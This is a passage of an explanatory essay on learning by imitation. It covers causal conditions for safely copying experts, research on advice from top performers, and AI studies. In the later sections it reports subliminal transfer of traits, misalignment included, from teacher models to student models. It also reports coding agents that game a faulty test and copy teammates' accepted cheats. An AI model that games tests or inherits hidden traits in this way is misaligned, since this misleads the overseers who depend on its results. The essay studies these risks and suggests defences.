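Experts also don't demonstrate how to find out what they already know. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, choosing the correct door earns 1, and the imitator can learn which door is correct in exchange for a 0.1 reduction in reward. An imitator that finds out first earns 0.9. One that copies the expert earns 0.5 on average, because the expert has no reason to check and the imitator is left to guess. Similarly, a doctor who has known a patient for ten years may skip questions that a new doctor needs to ask.

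### A condition for safe copying

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when copying an agent reproduces its performance. Its main example is a program that learns to drive from drone videos of a motorway. The videos show every car's speed and position, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver was watching. In a simplified version, a program that perfectly copies the driver's behaviour as seen from the drone scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

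In the simplest safe case, the imitator can see everything that influenced the expert's choice. More generally, imitation is safe if, given some set of facts the imitator can observe, everything else that influenced the choice affects the result only through that choice. The imitator should then choose each action as often as the expert did when those facts were the same. Suppose doctors choose between two antibiotics according to which is in the cupboard. An imitator doesn't need to know what is in the cupboard, because its contents affect patients only through the drug they get. Even if one drug is better, prescribing each as often as the doctors did gives the same average result. The nurses' phone calls, by contrast, reveal whether the patient has an infection, which affects both the prescription and the patient's health.

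Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the imitator knows only the recordings and which things influence which. If it also knows the actual probabilities, it can sometimes copy safely even when the condition fails.

The condition doesn't involve the expert's values. An imitator that meets it will do as well as the expert by the standard in question, even if it can't measure the results. This supports the view that a track record is reason enough to copy. But the imitator must also know what the expert was looking at, which a record of results doesn't show, and must want what the expert achieves.

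More information doesn't always help an imitator. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the imitator couldn't see the tail light of the car in front, but it could see a car on the left braking. The driver on the left was reacting both to that tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affected the result. An imitator that used only the speed of the car in front matched the expert's results almost exactly, with a difference of 0.002 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When it also took the other car's braking into account, the difference was 0.29. Among moments when the car on the left is braking, the hidden tail light is correlated with the weather, and therefore with the result.

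When an imitator can't get the information an expert uses, the expert can sometimes learn to act without it. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) train a teacher program to act only on information its student will also have. In one of their tasks, a teacher that sees in all directions can walk straight to a goal, but a student that sees only what is ahead must keep turning to look around. A teacher with the student's restricted view has to learn to turn as well, so its behaviour is worth copying. This method requires control over the teacher, which most imitators don't have.

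### Advice from people who succeed

A human imitator can ask the expert what matters, as the teams that visited the best cystic fibrosis programmes did when they interviewed staff. But experts may not know what makes them good at what they do, or may not be able to explain it.

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, tested this in studies with 8,693 adults. Most of the studies used a game in which players have a minute to find as many words as possible in a grid of letters. In the first study, most of the more than 1,100 participants said they would prefer advice from the best players. In the second, 100 people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. The researchers then recruited 2,085 new players and, after their first round, gave some of them advice from a randomly chosen adviser and the others none.

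The advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the other players. People who received the best players' advice thought it had helped more, although they didn't know how well their advisers had played. A similar study with darts had similar results.

To find out why, two assistants rated the advice on seven qualities, including how clear and how authoritative it sounded. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was. The best players made more suggestions, but that number did not correlate with how much the advice actually helped.

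The researchers suggest that skilled players may leave out basics they no longer think about, or may not be good at explaining. Players may also have been unable to use so many suggestions at once. *Top performers don’t always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) points out that, in that case, the longer advice might have proved better over months of practice. Young also notes that the study was about how to do something rather than what to do. An investor who can't teach investing may still be worth asking which shares to buy.

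A word game is very different from running a clinic, and a visitor who spends a day watching a clinic can notice things the staff forget to mention. Still, the study is a reason to test each part of a successful programme's explanation of its success.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the imitator has failed to pick up something the expert had. AI developers also have the opposite problem, because they often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written, and the student can pick up something from the teacher that the developers didn't want.

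In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Cloud's team told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any outputs that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations.

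In these experiments the teacher and the student were copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why that matters. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose the two models start with identical parameters, and a small change Δ to the teacher's parameters gives it the trait. Let *g* be the list of how strongly one output, such as the probability of writing 7, responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g* · Δ, where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by

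η(g · Δ)g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ in the same way. The result is η(*g* · Δ)², which is never negative. So each small step takes the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away, even if the output has nothing to do with owls. A student that started with other parameters would have a different *g*, and its steps might lead anywhere.

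Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between models with different starting parameters mostly failed, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start makes a big difference but isn't necessary. They tested number sequences with small models called Pythia. The table shows how often a student ended up preferring the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the typical increase in those cases.

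| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |

The models were small, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its text, those that shared a starting point with the teacher had no consistent advantage.

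Reading the training data is a poor defence against inherited traits. Gisler and colleagues had a model that favoured dolphins paraphrase sentences, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained a student on paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals. Its preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher than that of a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was much weaker for some other animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that once a trait has reached the first student, it fades only slowly as each student is used to train the next.

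A developer might choose a teacher model because it is excellent at mathematics, and check all of its solutions before training a student model on them. Even if every solution is correct, the student could still acquire a trait that nobody tested the teacher for.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

AI agents can also copy each other while they work, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, covering 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming task with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to recognise the test and return the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

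In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Each entry usually had an automatic label, "accepted" if the code had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The table gives results from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
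| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

These agents copied what had visibly worked, as a defender of track records might recommend, but it had worked only by the standard of a faulty test. They seem to have taken the label partly as permission, since they copied the same code much more often when it was marked as accepted. They could also learn from the code how to pass a test that honest solutions always failed, which would explain why many copied it even after it had been rejected.

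In teams that began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, without an example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with this sentence and in 4 of 68 without it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted a single cheat in each network. Without any labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but after a warning 82% of agents still copied a cheat that had already been accepted, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

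The evidence is less clear on how far the habit carries over to other work. In one experiment, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so that result may not hold everywhere. Most cheating rates are measured on agents working alone, and they may be poor predictors of how often the same agents cheat in a team.

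### Checks an imitator can make

An imitator should judge a copy by how it performs in use, because the driving programs that best predicted the demonstrations were the worst at driving. The imitator can first test the copy in a simulator or under supervision. It can also change one thing at a time to see what the copy responds to. For example, if the program brakes on an empty road when someone switches on the dashboard light by hand, it has learned the wrong cause for braking.

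Comparing the copy with a simple rule that ignores the expert also helps. In the example with two doors, about 200 tries each would usually be enough to show that always going left beats copying. If the copy does no better than the simple rule, the expert may be using information that the imitator lacks. One way to check is to ask the expert to decide some cases using only what the imitator can see. A doctor who hesitates when given only the written record will probably say what is missing.

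Developers who train a student model on a teacher model's output can train a second student on the output of a neutral version of the teacher, as Gisler and colleagues did, and compare the two students. They can also test the teacher directly for unwanted traits and record which model produced which data. Choosing a teacher whose starting parameters differ from the student's may reduce the risk, but Tang and colleagues' results show that some risk remains.

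For teams of agents, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before that. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

A cystic fibrosis centre that wants to copy a successful programme's early use of antibiotics could first treat a random half of its patients this way and compare lung function and resistant infections in the two groups. If the patients treated early do no better, the staff can find out what else the programme does, such as phoning families every week.
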